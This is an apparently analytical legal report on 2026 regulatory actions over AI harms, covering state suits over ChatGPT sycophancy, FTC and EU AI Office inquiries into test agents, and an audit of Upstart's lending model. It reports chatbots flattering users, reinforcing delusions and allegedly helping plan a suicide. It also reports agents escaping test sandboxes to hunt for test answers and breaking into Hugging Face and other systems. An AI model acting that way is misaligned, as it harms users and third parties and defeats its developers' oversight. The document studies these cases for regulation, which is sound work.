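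The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) sets out the longest public version of the theory. It alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be reluctant to disagree and to talk like a sympathetic person, with first-person pronouns, emotional language and a memory of earlier conversations. According to the complaint, this kept users talking longer, which gave OpenAI more training data and more paying subscribers. Some users allegedly came to trust the chatbot so much that they followed dangerous advice or lost touch with reality, while OpenAI told the public that safety was "core to our mission".

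Florida's most detailed example is Allan Brooks, who started out chatting with ChatGPT about mathematics. It told him he had made a discovery that could break modern encryption. When he asked whether it was role-playing, it said no. It also told him he needed a paid subscription to develop the theory, and he bought one. A former OpenAI safety researcher who examined the logs found ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%. His story fits consumer law unusually well because the flattery led to a purchase.

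Other examples are much graver. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to Florida, the chatbot encouraged him and helped him plan his death. Florida also describes several killings by people who had used the chatbot.

Florida also alleges a process failure: that in 2024 OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and replaced months of safety testing with one week. Florida lists offering a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing" among OpenAI's unfair practices. Missing tests were also central to the Rite Aid case. Florida also claims deception on the same facts, alleging that OpenAI falsely represented its testing as adequate.

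### How strong the evidence on sycophancy is

Florida's general evidence is weaker than its individual stories. It cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT gave users some version of "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Many requests deserve a yes, so a useful measure would count how often ChatGPT agreed with something false or dangerous. Florida also cites a four-week study in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier. But lonely people may talk to it more, and researchers face the same problem with Instagram. Some of the most alarming quotations come from studies of companion chatbots that Florida does not identify as ChatGPT.

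The chat logs are better evidence than anything the states had about a particular teenager's Instagram feed, because they preserve what the chatbot wrote and when. A judge can see whether ChatGPT challenged a delusion or encouraged it. The logs cannot show what the user would have done without ChatGPT, but a state does not need to prove that for a deception claim.

Florida also claims more about OpenAI's intentions than the attorneys general did in their December letter. They wrote that sycophancy can arise "in ways unintended by the developer". Florida, whose attorney general signed that letter, now alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to manipulate people into longer conversations. The best admission it has from OpenAI is an April 29, 2025 statement that GPT-4o had given responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update it had released a few days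 earlier and then withdrawn. Raine had died earlier that month, so the statement is weak evidence about the version he used, and it does not show that OpenAI wanted the effect.

Florida may not need to prove intent, because the unfairness test does not depend on it. To obtain penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, however, Florida has to show that OpenAI knew or should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. OpenAI would have difficulty claiming that it was unaware of sycophancy after April 2025.

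### New York's subpoena

On June 12, eleven days after Florida sued, New York served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a reported 42 attorneys general. Colorado is also among the states leading the investigation, according to the ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*. The subpoena is not public, but Goddard (2026), in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, quotes The Wall Street Journal's list of its topics, which range from advertising and health data to "deep learning models" and "model sycophancy". The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) reports that OpenAI would not say which states were involved.

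The FTC did not list sycophancy among its subjects in 2023. By 2026 a group of state investigators was asking about it by name, although the term had until recently interested mainly AI researchers. The subpoena also covered many other subjects, so New York and its partners had evidently not settled on a theory.

### Eight suits on one day

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14, each in its own state court. All except Arizona have Republican attorneys general. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer article, reports that the states rely mainly on consumer protection law rather than product liability, following the example of New Mexico's case against Meta. They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to build trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical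 advice and helping people plan violence.

The states also added a subject that Florida could not have raised in June, because it was in July that an OpenAI agent hacked into another AI company. One of the suits refers to "cyberhacking agents". Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Besides penalties and changes to ChatGPT, the states want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. That request has little to do with agreeable chatbots or teenagers, and a judge may question whether a consumer protection law can support it.

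The topics of New York's subpoena overlap heavily with the claims in the nine suits, but they do not match completely.

| Reported topic of the subpoena | Florida's consumer law claims | The eight suits, as the press describes them |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | False assurances about safety, reliability and testing | False assurances about safety and testing |
| Engagement and retention | Features that promote compulsive use | Agreeable, engaging design that builds trust |
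| Sycophancy | Flattery that draws users into longer conversations | Reinforcement of users' delusions |
| Minors | No adequate age checks or parental consent | Harm to teenagers; discouraging them from telling parents what they share |
| Seniors | No separate claim | None reported |
| Consumer and health data | Withholding the risk that ChatGPT asks for sensitive information | Encouraging teenagers to share personal information |
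| Models and company policies | Inadequate safety testing | Inadequate safety testing |
| Not on the reported list | Advice on violence; cognitive decline | Advice on violence; agents that hacked other companies |

The press list is only a summary, so a subject missing from it may still be in the subpoena. The emphasis is clearer in the suits, where the states turned nearly every topic into a claim about either how OpenAI designed the chatbot or what the company said in public. The states do not allege the reputational harm that was at issue in 2023. Florida does complain that ChatGPT is unreliable, but the victims it describes are people who believed the answers, such as lawyers who cited invented cases, not people whom ChatGPT defamed.

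### Whether the eight states used the coalition's evidence

Florida sued before OpenAI produced anything in response to New York's subpoena, so its complaint cannot have used that material. The complaint relies almost entirely on press reports, published research, private lawsuits and OpenAI's own publications.

It is less certain whether the eight states used the coalition's evidence. States in a joint investigation often pool their evidence, as theinnovationattorney explains in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, and the eight had four months between the subpoena and the suits. But no published account says they used the coalition's documents, and nobody has published a list of the coalition's members. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, says the members are the signers of the December letter. If that is right, at least three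 of the eight were not members, because Arizona, Kansas and Nebraska did not sign.

Two other documents suggest that the eight states had different sources. Florida had accused OpenAI of claiming "adequate safety testing while actively undermining safety in the pursuit of profit." The Associated Press summarized the October suits in almost the same words, so the states may well have copied parts of Florida's complaint. In August, Iowa had led a group of 15 states, including Arkansas, Idaho and Kansas, in a letter to OpenAI about the July hacking incident, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). In the letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), which drew on press coverage, the states told OpenAI that it "may have violated" the law and asked it to preserve documents.

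The eight states most likely coordinated with one another but acted separately from New York's investigation. That investigation was still under way when they sued, according to the Platformer article, and no outcome has been announced since.

If the eight states did act without the coalition's documents, they gave up a considerable advantage. In the Meta case, internal presentations showed what the company's researchers believed about notifications and time spent on Instagram. The equivalent here would be records of how much weight OpenAI gave to users' ratings, what it found when it tested for sycophancy, and who decided to release the model anyway. The states can still demand those records during the lawsuits, but they have already had to choose their claims.

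### What OpenAI answers

OpenAI has not publicly refused to cooperate. When the coalition's subpoena became known, the company said it took the attorneys general's concerns seriously and would "engage constructively" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). It disputed Florida's allegations and pointed to its age-detection tools, default protections for users whose age it does not know, and parental controls (Top Class Actions, 2026).

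OpenAI answered the eight states in more detail. It said it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with stronger protections on subjects such as suicide. According to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, it also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information or practical tasks, and that they average under 15 minutes a day on it. OpenAI wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company."

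The average is less reassuring than it seems because it can hide a few heavy users. If 97 teenagers out of 100 use ChatGPT for ten minutes a day and three use it for two and a half hours, the average is still only about 14 minutes. The states are worried about heavy users like these three. The new protections may help them, but Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for children, said in October that some did not work as intended. Better protections in August 2026 would not make an earlier assurance of safety true, but they might persuade a judge to order fewer changes at OpenAI.

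In court, OpenAI will probably argue that ChatGPT's answers are speech that the First Amendment protects, and that the people who came to harm were in crisis before they opened the app. Both arguments would be stronger against the claims about design than against those about false assurances. OpenAI is also less likely than Meta to succeed with a section 230 defense, because ChatGPT writes its own answers. The Next Web reports that courts have rejected this defense for chatbots.

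### Are investigators just looking for something to charge?

A company in OpenAI's position could object that the authorities decided to investigate it before they had a violation in mind, and have been looking for one since. The FTC asked about defamation and data leaks, then about companionship. The states added sycophancy, advertising, health data and the elderly. Each demand costs money to answer, and a company that receives enough of them will hand over something embarrassing. The FTC's apparent silence since 2023 strengthens the objection, because the company and its users never learned whether the original concern was justified.

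*Morton Salt* lets an agency demand records to satisfy itself that a company is obeying the law. Agencies also have a practical reason to investigate before the harm is defined. Officials could not have named the right harm in July 2023, when ChatGPT was less than eight months old and neither GPT-4o nor ChatGPT's memory feature existed. Many of the conversations in Florida's complaint took place in 2025. When a product and its uses change this quickly, an agency that keeps asking its original questions will miss new injuries. It also needs the developer's records, because outsiders can see that a chatbot flatters people but not how the developer weighted users' ratings.

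This answer justifies asking about new subjects, but not about everything. By December 2025, the attorneys general knew enough to describe how sycophancy arises and which laws it might break. New York could have asked for documents on the training changes, test results and complaints related to sycophancy, and explained why it needed them. If its subpoena requests documents on "deep learning models" in terms as general as the press summary, OpenAI has good reason to ask New York to narrow the request.

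## Agents that left their test environments: the FTC and the EU AI Office, 2026

In 2026, the FTC and the EU's AI Office made inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, about AI agents that had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. Unlike the states that sued over ChatGPT, the two authorities could not point to users who had been harmed. OpenAI never planned to sell the model that was mainly responsible for its incident. By early December, neither authority had publicly accused either company of a violation.

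### What the companies disclosed

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had left an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for answers to the test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI product, and another was a more capable research prototype.

The announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On July 30, it reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. The incidents involved six runs, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The models included Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helped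 it run the tests. Neither Anthropic nor the three organizations had noticed the break-ins until that week, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

### What the FTC has asked for

An FTC spokesperson confirmed on September 30 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) dates the start to the summer. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that the investigation began before OpenAI's July 21 announcement, but does not say how she knows. Both accounts can be right if the FTC started in early summer.

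If it did, OpenAI's announcement cannot have prompted the investigation, and the theory under which it was opened is unknown. One candidate comes from a policy statement that the FTC proposed on July 1. According to Reed Smith (2026), the statement would apply consumer law to AI companies that manipulate their systems' behavior "contrary to reasonable consumer expectations". That theory concerns deceiving users and has little to do with hacking. No public document connects the statement to the investigation.

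On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News but declined to comment further. What the public knows about their contents comes from one unnamed person, quoted by Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. According to this person, each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for:

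- documents about security incidents and safeguards;
- marketing materials; and
- documents about the company's privacy policies.

The same person said that the FTC plans to make top executives testify about their products and will later send demands to outside AI organizations. These may include METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites an earlier CBS report that the agency planned to ask METR for information. METR would be a useful witness because it investigated the behavior of OpenAI's models with Redwood Research, another research group, and published its own findings in August. The FTC could compare METR's records with OpenAI's account.

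The FTC Act requires the demands to describe the suspected conduct, but the demands are not public, so outsiders cannot check how they describe it. The FTC should find the conduct easier to describe than the CFPB did in the college accreditor case, because the companies have published their own descriptions of it.

OpenAI told Axios that safety was a top priority and that the company would "engage constructively with the FTC", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*. She found no statement from Anthropic in the reports.

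FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said that companies should not release unsafe AI systems. He has also accused AI firms of trying to frighten Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" that would keep out smaller competitors. An investigator could search the marketing materials for statements that made the models seem safer than they were, to pursue the first criticism, or more dangerous than they were, to pursue the second.

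### Who was the injured consumer?

An unfairness charge requires substantial injury to consumers, actual or likely. The statute, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2023), lets the FTC consider public policy as evidence but not as the main basis for its decision. So the FTC would have to show that careless testing of AI agents hurt consumers or was likely to, not just that it is bad policy.

Hugging Face is the obvious victim, since it had to investigate the break-in and repair its systems. The FTC has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers when somebody cheated them in a purchase, but Hugging Face did not suffer this loss as OpenAI's customer. It also has not behaved like an aggrieved party. Its chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in a quotation that OpenAI published with its announcement.

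Hugging Face's users are closer to the people the statute is meant to protect, but the companies' accounts of what happened to the users' data conflict. On August 24, Hugging Face's policy manager, Ian Reynolds, said at a public event that "no datasets, models or other user records were read" (MLex (2026)). Two days later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) stated that the agents had obtained "limited private data" and that GPT-5.6 Sol agents had copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Reynolds may not have counted this material as user records. The FTC could learn from the companies' documents whose data it was, but the owner could easily be a research group rather than a consumer.

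OpenAI also found that its models had entered four accounts on four other online services during the incident. If those accounts belong to individuals, their owners may be the closest the case has to injured consumers. OpenAI has not said who owns the accounts or whether the owners lost anything. Anthropic declined to name the three organizations its models entered, so the public cannot tell whether those organizations held anyone's personal records.

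The last possible group is everyone a future incident might hurt. Under the FTC's 1980 policy letter on unfairness, a significant risk of concrete harm can count as substantial injury. OpenAI supplied some evidence of that risk when it called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed. A public interest law group made a similar argument when it sued OpenAI on September 29 over a practice that "threatens serious harm on the public," as Walker reports.

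The FTC would have to show that injury was likely, not just possible. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs reached outside systems, or about one in 23,500. Any single run was very unlikely to do so, but a company that ran as many tests in the same way would expect several break-ins. The FTC would therefore want to treat the whole testing program as the practice. It would still have to explain why the next break-in was likely to hurt consumers, given that the known ones mostly resulted in lost time for companies.

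The FTC's objection to its Rytr order concerned misuse by customers. It does not apply here, because the companies' own agents broke in during company tests. However, the Rite Aid case involved injured shoppers, and no comparable victims are known here.

### The rest of the unfairness test

If the FTC could identify injured consumers, it would find the other parts of the test easier to meet. People cannot stop one company's agent from taking their data from another company. In Anthropic's incidents, for example, even the organizations that ran the systems had not noticed.

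The FTC would then weigh the injury against the benefits of the practice. The companies can reasonably argue that testing protects the public, because developers have to know what a model can do before they can choose safeguards. Developers also have to switch some safeguards off to measure a model's full hacking ability. But these arguments justify testing dangerous models, but not in an environment they can leave. As in the Rite Aid case, the relevant benefit is whatever the company gained by not taking better precautions. OpenAI described that benefit when it wrote that its stricter controls after the incident came "at the cost of research velocity".

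The FTC could also argue that OpenAI missed warnings. According to OpenAI's August account, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were gaining unauthorized internet access. The managers handling a related security problem on July 5 did not understand how serious it was, and the company resumed its hacking tests after making repairs. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. The missed warnings resemble the failure to monitor that the FTC alleged against Rite Aid. They would help to prove that OpenAI was careless, but they would not prove that a consumer was hurt.

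Lawyers disagree about whether consumer law should apply. Alan Raul, who heads the Future of Privacy Forum and teaches at Harvard Law School, told MLex that it was a "stretch" to use it against a noncommercial internal test that did not directly affect consumers. He thought a creative lawyer could make the argument but a wise judge would reject it. Daniel Wilf-Townsend of Georgetown was more optimistic about state laws, because an attorney general can often use them without tying the case to a specific consumer. Alabama, which in late August subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, has a law that ends with a catch-all ban on "unconscionable" practices. The FTC has less freedom because its statute requires an injury to consumers.

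Raul and Wilf-Townsend were discussing state law, but Raul's objection is also a good argument against a federal unfairness charge. Unless the FTC's documents show that somebody lost data or money, the charge would depend on a prediction about future incidents.

### Which safety statements could be deceptive?

A deception charge would require a misleading statement or omission, but not an injured consumer. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology suggested to MLex that a state could compare what OpenAI wrote about safety, including in blog posts, with what it did. The FTC could make the same comparison. Dong acknowledged that false-advertising cases usually concern material such as television commercials, but thought OpenAI's emphasis on safety could count as part of its brand.

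OpenAI's statements about the incident show what such a comparison might involve.

| OpenAI's statement | What the FTC could check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Its benchmarks "run in a highly isolated environment" (July 21) | Records of how well the environment contained the models | The same announcement told readers that the models had got out |
| "No models planned for upcoming release" took part in exploiting Hugging Face (July 28) | Which models took part | GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but the original announcement had named it |
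| The events "did not affect OpenAI customer data, product functionality, or availability" (August 26) | Access logs and outside investigators' findings | Nothing published contradicts it |
| It takes its responsibility to prepare for risks "seriously" (July 28) | Little | Too vague to prove false |

The statement about customer data is the best one to test, because it is specific and many customers would care whether it was true. OpenAI says it worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, so the FTC would have records to compare the statement with. If the records support it, the FTC has no deception charge to bring over it.

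Earlier statements might better support a deception claim. If a company describes its test environment as secure and then discovers that agents can leave it, the description can count as deception even if the company believed it. The company has much less of an excuse if it repeats the description after its own staff have seen agents reach the internet. For OpenAI, the period to examine is therefore from late May to July 21. The marketing materials the FTC requested may contain such statements, though reports on the investigation have not mentioned any.

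The FTC would also have to show that the statement mattered to the customers it was aimed at. A business about to let an OpenAI agent work inside its network probably cares how well OpenAI contains its research prototypes, while someone who uses a chatbot to plan dinners may not. A deception case would be more convincing if it concerned claims made to businesses like this.

On September 29, companies signed a pledge at the White House to police their own AI development. Walker notes that its rules resemble what the companies were already doing. The pledge came too late to make anything they said before the summer incidents deceptive, but the FTC might have a simpler case against a company that later broke a public promise in it.

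### What the AI Office has asked for

The AI Office can act without finding an injured consumer. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, most of which had already applied for a year without enforcement. Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists its main powers. It can request information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce risks. In serious cases, it can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

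Before using these powers, the AI Office prefers to hold what it calls technical compliance dialogues. If a company's documents are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model directly and demand access to it, including its source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The Commission can also fine a company just for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation, according to a lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

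The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents on July 31, two days before its powers began, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Reports differ on when it sent its first formal requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), dated September 9, places them in "this week", but they had gone out by August 26, when Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies had received them.

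Nemko Digital is more helpful about what the requests covered. It separates a set about copyright, which went to more than 30 companies, from a set about security, which went only to selected developers of the most advanced models. The security requests asked about:

- protection of models and their physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or other AI systems;
- the access that developers give outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations; and
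- monitoring of how people use a model after its release.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the same three subjects in October: security, external evaluation and monitoring of use. She spoke to the AI Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts on October 9 and at a conference in Dublin on October 14. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she told the panel the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In Dublin, she did not name the companies.

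Euronews reported the same day that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had provided voluntarily were insufficient. In December, a Commission spokesperson confirmed on the record that both companies had received requests and replied.

It is less clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests in August or October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates them to October. That is probably right, although Virkkunen's October speeches alone do not establish it. She said the earlier security requests had not gone to every provider because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some. OpenAI and Anthropic were in talks with the Commission at the end of July, so they may have been among those providers. Unnamed people also told Bloomberg that the Commission had asked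 the two companies for more detail about the breaches and whether these had affected organizations in the EU. Those questions are narrower than the August ones. Most likely, the Commission sent a general set of requests in August and separate ones to OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. Its unnamed sources expected them to start in December or January. The spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment. In August, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe had said the company had worked closely with the Commission on implementing the Act.

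### The duties in Article 55

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly meaning the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause harm on a large scale. European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes loss of control and cyber offence among the risks. The summer incidents involved both, since the agents went where their developers did not want them to go and then hacked somebody. A provider has four main duties:

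1. evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including tests that try to make it misbehave;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it;
3. record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay; and
4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties specify what a provider must work on but not how well it must perform. The Act does not say how often an agent may escape from a test or how many safeguards make cybersecurity adequate. It is also unclear which break-ins a provider must report. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, so a break-in that mainly takes up a company's staff time may not qualify.

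The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. It is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Until the EU adopts formal standards, a provider can rely on the Code to show that it complies with Article 55. Providers that do not follow the Code must show compliance in another adequate way.

Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a company writes a framework for managing systemic risks. The company identifies the risks, estimates them, decides in advance what level it will accept, and reports to the AI Office on whether its model stays within that level. The Code defines these steps much more clearly than the acceptable level of risk, which the company largely proposes itself.

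Once a company has written down an estimate, the AI Office can compare it with what happens. Suppose a lab had estimated that one test run in 100,000 would reach an outside system. Over the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, the lab would have expected about 1.4 cases. If the runs were independent, the chance of six or more would be only about 0.3%, so six cases would strongly suggest that the estimate was too low. But Anthropic's six cases all involved the same partner's test environment, so one mistake could have caused several of them, which makes six less surprising. The calculation also doesn't show whether a risk of one in 100,000 was acceptable.

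### Does the Act cover a test inside a company?

Before the AI Office can judge the companies' risk assessments, it has to decide whether either of two research exemptions applies. Article 2(6) excludes AI models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service.

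Lawyers argued in October that the research exemption puts the incidents out of the AI Office's reach, Constantin reports. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Act regulates models that companies offer or use in the EU, and Article 2(8) leaves earlier testing alone.
2. The agents broke into other organizations' systems during tests.
3. OpenAI never intended to release its prototype, so the prototype never reached the stage at which the exemption ends.
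4. The AI Office therefore has no authority over how the companies ran the tests, even if they ran them badly.

Article 2(8) supports this argument better than Article 2(6). Article 2(6) requires that science be the sole purpose, which a commercial lab would have trouble showing because it usually trains a prototype partly to learn how to build its next product. Article 2(8) requires only that the testing come before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

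Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the exception probably does not cover agents that reached the internet by accident. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and OpenAI wanted its agents to stay inside the test environment.

The AI Office's best answer is that it would be enforcing a duty attached to models the companies already sell. Stanciuc reports that the unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument also has several steps:

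1. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that fall under Article 55.
2. Article 55 requires them to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use.
3. An agent that can leave a test environment and hack other organizations is a systemic risk, or at least evidence of one.
4. If a company's assessment missed this risk or underestimated it, the company may have broken a duty that already applied to it.

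The word "development" in Article 55 supports this argument, because a provider cannot assess the risks of developing a model by looking only at what happens after its release. The Code of Practice also calls for risk management throughout a model's life, including before it goes on the market. But a company could reply that Article 55 covers the development of models with systemic risk, and that a prototype outside the Act's definition is not one. If the AI Office could examine every internal test by calling it part of a risk assessment, Article 2(8) would give the largest developers very little protection.

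The AI Office's position is therefore strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already offering that model in the EU when it ran the July tests, those tests did not come before release and Article 2(8) does not cover them. But OpenAI blames its prototype for most of the break-in. Anthropic may have a better claim to the exemption, since Axios describes the company's tests as pre-deployment.

The AI Office could also use the duty to protect models with adequate cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's August account, the company's agents gained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure. If that infrastructure held or gave access to models that OpenAI was selling, the AI Office could ask whether the company had protected them properly. It would then be examining the security of a product, and the exemption for testing a prototype would matter much less. The August requests already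 included questions about theft of models by other AI systems.

No court has interpreted these exemptions in a case like this. Judging by the text, the AI Office seems to have the better argument about models already on the market, while the companies seem to have the better one about a prototype they kept in-house.

### A missing victim and a missing standard

The FTC and the AI Office are looking at the same incidents, but each lacks a different part of a theory of harm.

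| | FTC | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Avoid unfair and deceptive practices | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure models |
| Is injury necessary? | For unfairness, yes, though likely injury is enough | No, for the duty to assess risks |
| Internal tests | No specific exemption | Exempt before release, though lawyers dispute how far |
| Hardest part to prove | Substantial injury to consumers | That a risk assessment was inadequate |
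| Result of a first violation | Usually an order, with fines if the company breaks it | Possibly a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |

The FTC has a well-developed test for consumer injury, but there may be no injured consumers to apply it to. Its easiest option is to charge deception, as other agencies in this position have done, if it can find a misleading statement. It could also wait to see whether its documents show harm to consumers. Any order it obtained would have to specify what the companies must do, because the *LabMD* court refused to enforce a general duty to be reasonable. Such an order could include measures OpenAI has already announced, such as more isolated test environments and tighter restrictions on internet access.

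The AI Office can act before anyone has suffered a loss, but it has to explain what a good assessment would have contained. Treating the incidents as proof of a bad assessment would be unfair, since a careful company can estimate a risk correctly and still be unlucky. The AI Office would do better to start with what the companies knew. In late May, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet. If the company did not change its written assessment before resuming testing in July, the AI Office could criticize that assessment without first deciding what level of risk is acceptable.

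## Auditing a frontier model when the harm has not been specified

The FTC and the AI Office both need to know how OpenAI's and Anthropic's models behave and how carefully the companies tested them, but neither could give an examiner a complete list of things to check. The nearest precedent comes from lending. Between December 2020 and March 2024, a law firm examined the AI model of the online lender Upstart under an agreement with two advocacy groups. The firm had the lender's data and cooperation, and it knew which laws mattered. The project still ended in deadlock over how much accuracy the lender should give up to reduce a racial gap in approvals.

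### Audits with and without a pass mark

An audit against a fixed standard begins with a list of requirements and a way to check whether the company has met each one. For example, an auditor might send a chatbot 1,000 requests for help with making a nerve agent and require it to refuse at least 995. An open-ended audit might begin by asking what happens to people who talk to the chatbot for six hours a day. The auditor doesn't know whether they will lose sleep, lose money, develop delusions or come to no harm, so she can't set a pass mark in advance.

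In either kind of audit, an auditor working under contract lacks an agency's powers to compel documents, question staff under oath and have a court settle disputes over its demands. If the company withholds its training logs, she can report the refusal or resign. An employee who misleads her in an interview has not committed perjury. If she and the company disagree about whether a behavior is harmful, no judge will decide the matter unless their contract provides for it.

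### The bargain between Upstart and its critics

Upstart's AI model sets interest rates and approves loans for partner banks, which made 1.3 million loans through Upstart's platform in 2021, according to the CFPB. The model considers where applicants went to college. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants from historically Black colleges and Hispanic-serving institutions paid more than similar applicants from elsewhere. Upstart disputed this. Before any audit began, it switched from grouping colleges by entrance-test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted those incomes so that the average for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial minority equaled the average for other colleges.

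In December 2020, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organization, agreed with Upstart to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Under the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), Upstart would pay up to $1.75 million, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The monitor chose the tests and had the final say on its reports, but it could not publish Upstart's specific results. Upstart had to supply the data for the tests but could withhold its source code and similar secrets unless the monitor decided that it reasonably needed them.

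In return, the two groups promised not to sue Upstart for lending discrimination during the agreement. If Upstart rejected a recommendation, the groups could end the agreement and then sue, but they could not ask a court to make Upstart comply. A court could enforce only the confidentiality terms.

### What the monitor measured

The monitor asked whether any of the model's inputs was a close proxy for a protected characteristic such as race. It also asked whether the model approved some groups less often than others and, if so, whether a different model would perform about as well with a smaller gap in approval rates.

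Upstart did not have applicants' race on file, so the monitor estimated it from surnames and addresses, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021). An applicant with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being White counted as half a person in each group. The monitor then divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group. For example, if a lender approves 45% of Black applicants and 54% of White applicants, the ratio is 0.83.

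The monitor looked for a fairer model whenever a ratio was below 0.90 and chance was unlikely to explain it. Only the ratio for Black applicants was that low. Unlike New York's regulator in the Apple Card case, the monitor did not hold credit characteristics constant, because doing so can hide an unnecessary gap.

The monitor found no single input likely to be a proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. But an AI model can combine inputs in ways nobody planned, and the monitor could not test whether any of those combinations was a proxy.

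### The search for a fairer model

To find alternatives, the monitor used software to try many subsets of Upstart's inputs and varied the settings that control how the model learns. It retrained the model for each candidate, then measured the approval gaps and the prediction error. Upstart's measure of error reflected how well the model predicted both defaults and early repayments, since either can reduce what a lender earns.

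A candidate that reduced the gap for Black applicants could still fail, for example by creating a large new gap for another group. Most candidates were too inaccurate or did not improve approval ratios. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) discusses two candidates in detail, and the table compares them with Upstart's existing model. The points in the table are units of Upstart's confidential error measure.

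| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | At least 0.90 |
| Applicants who would accept a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
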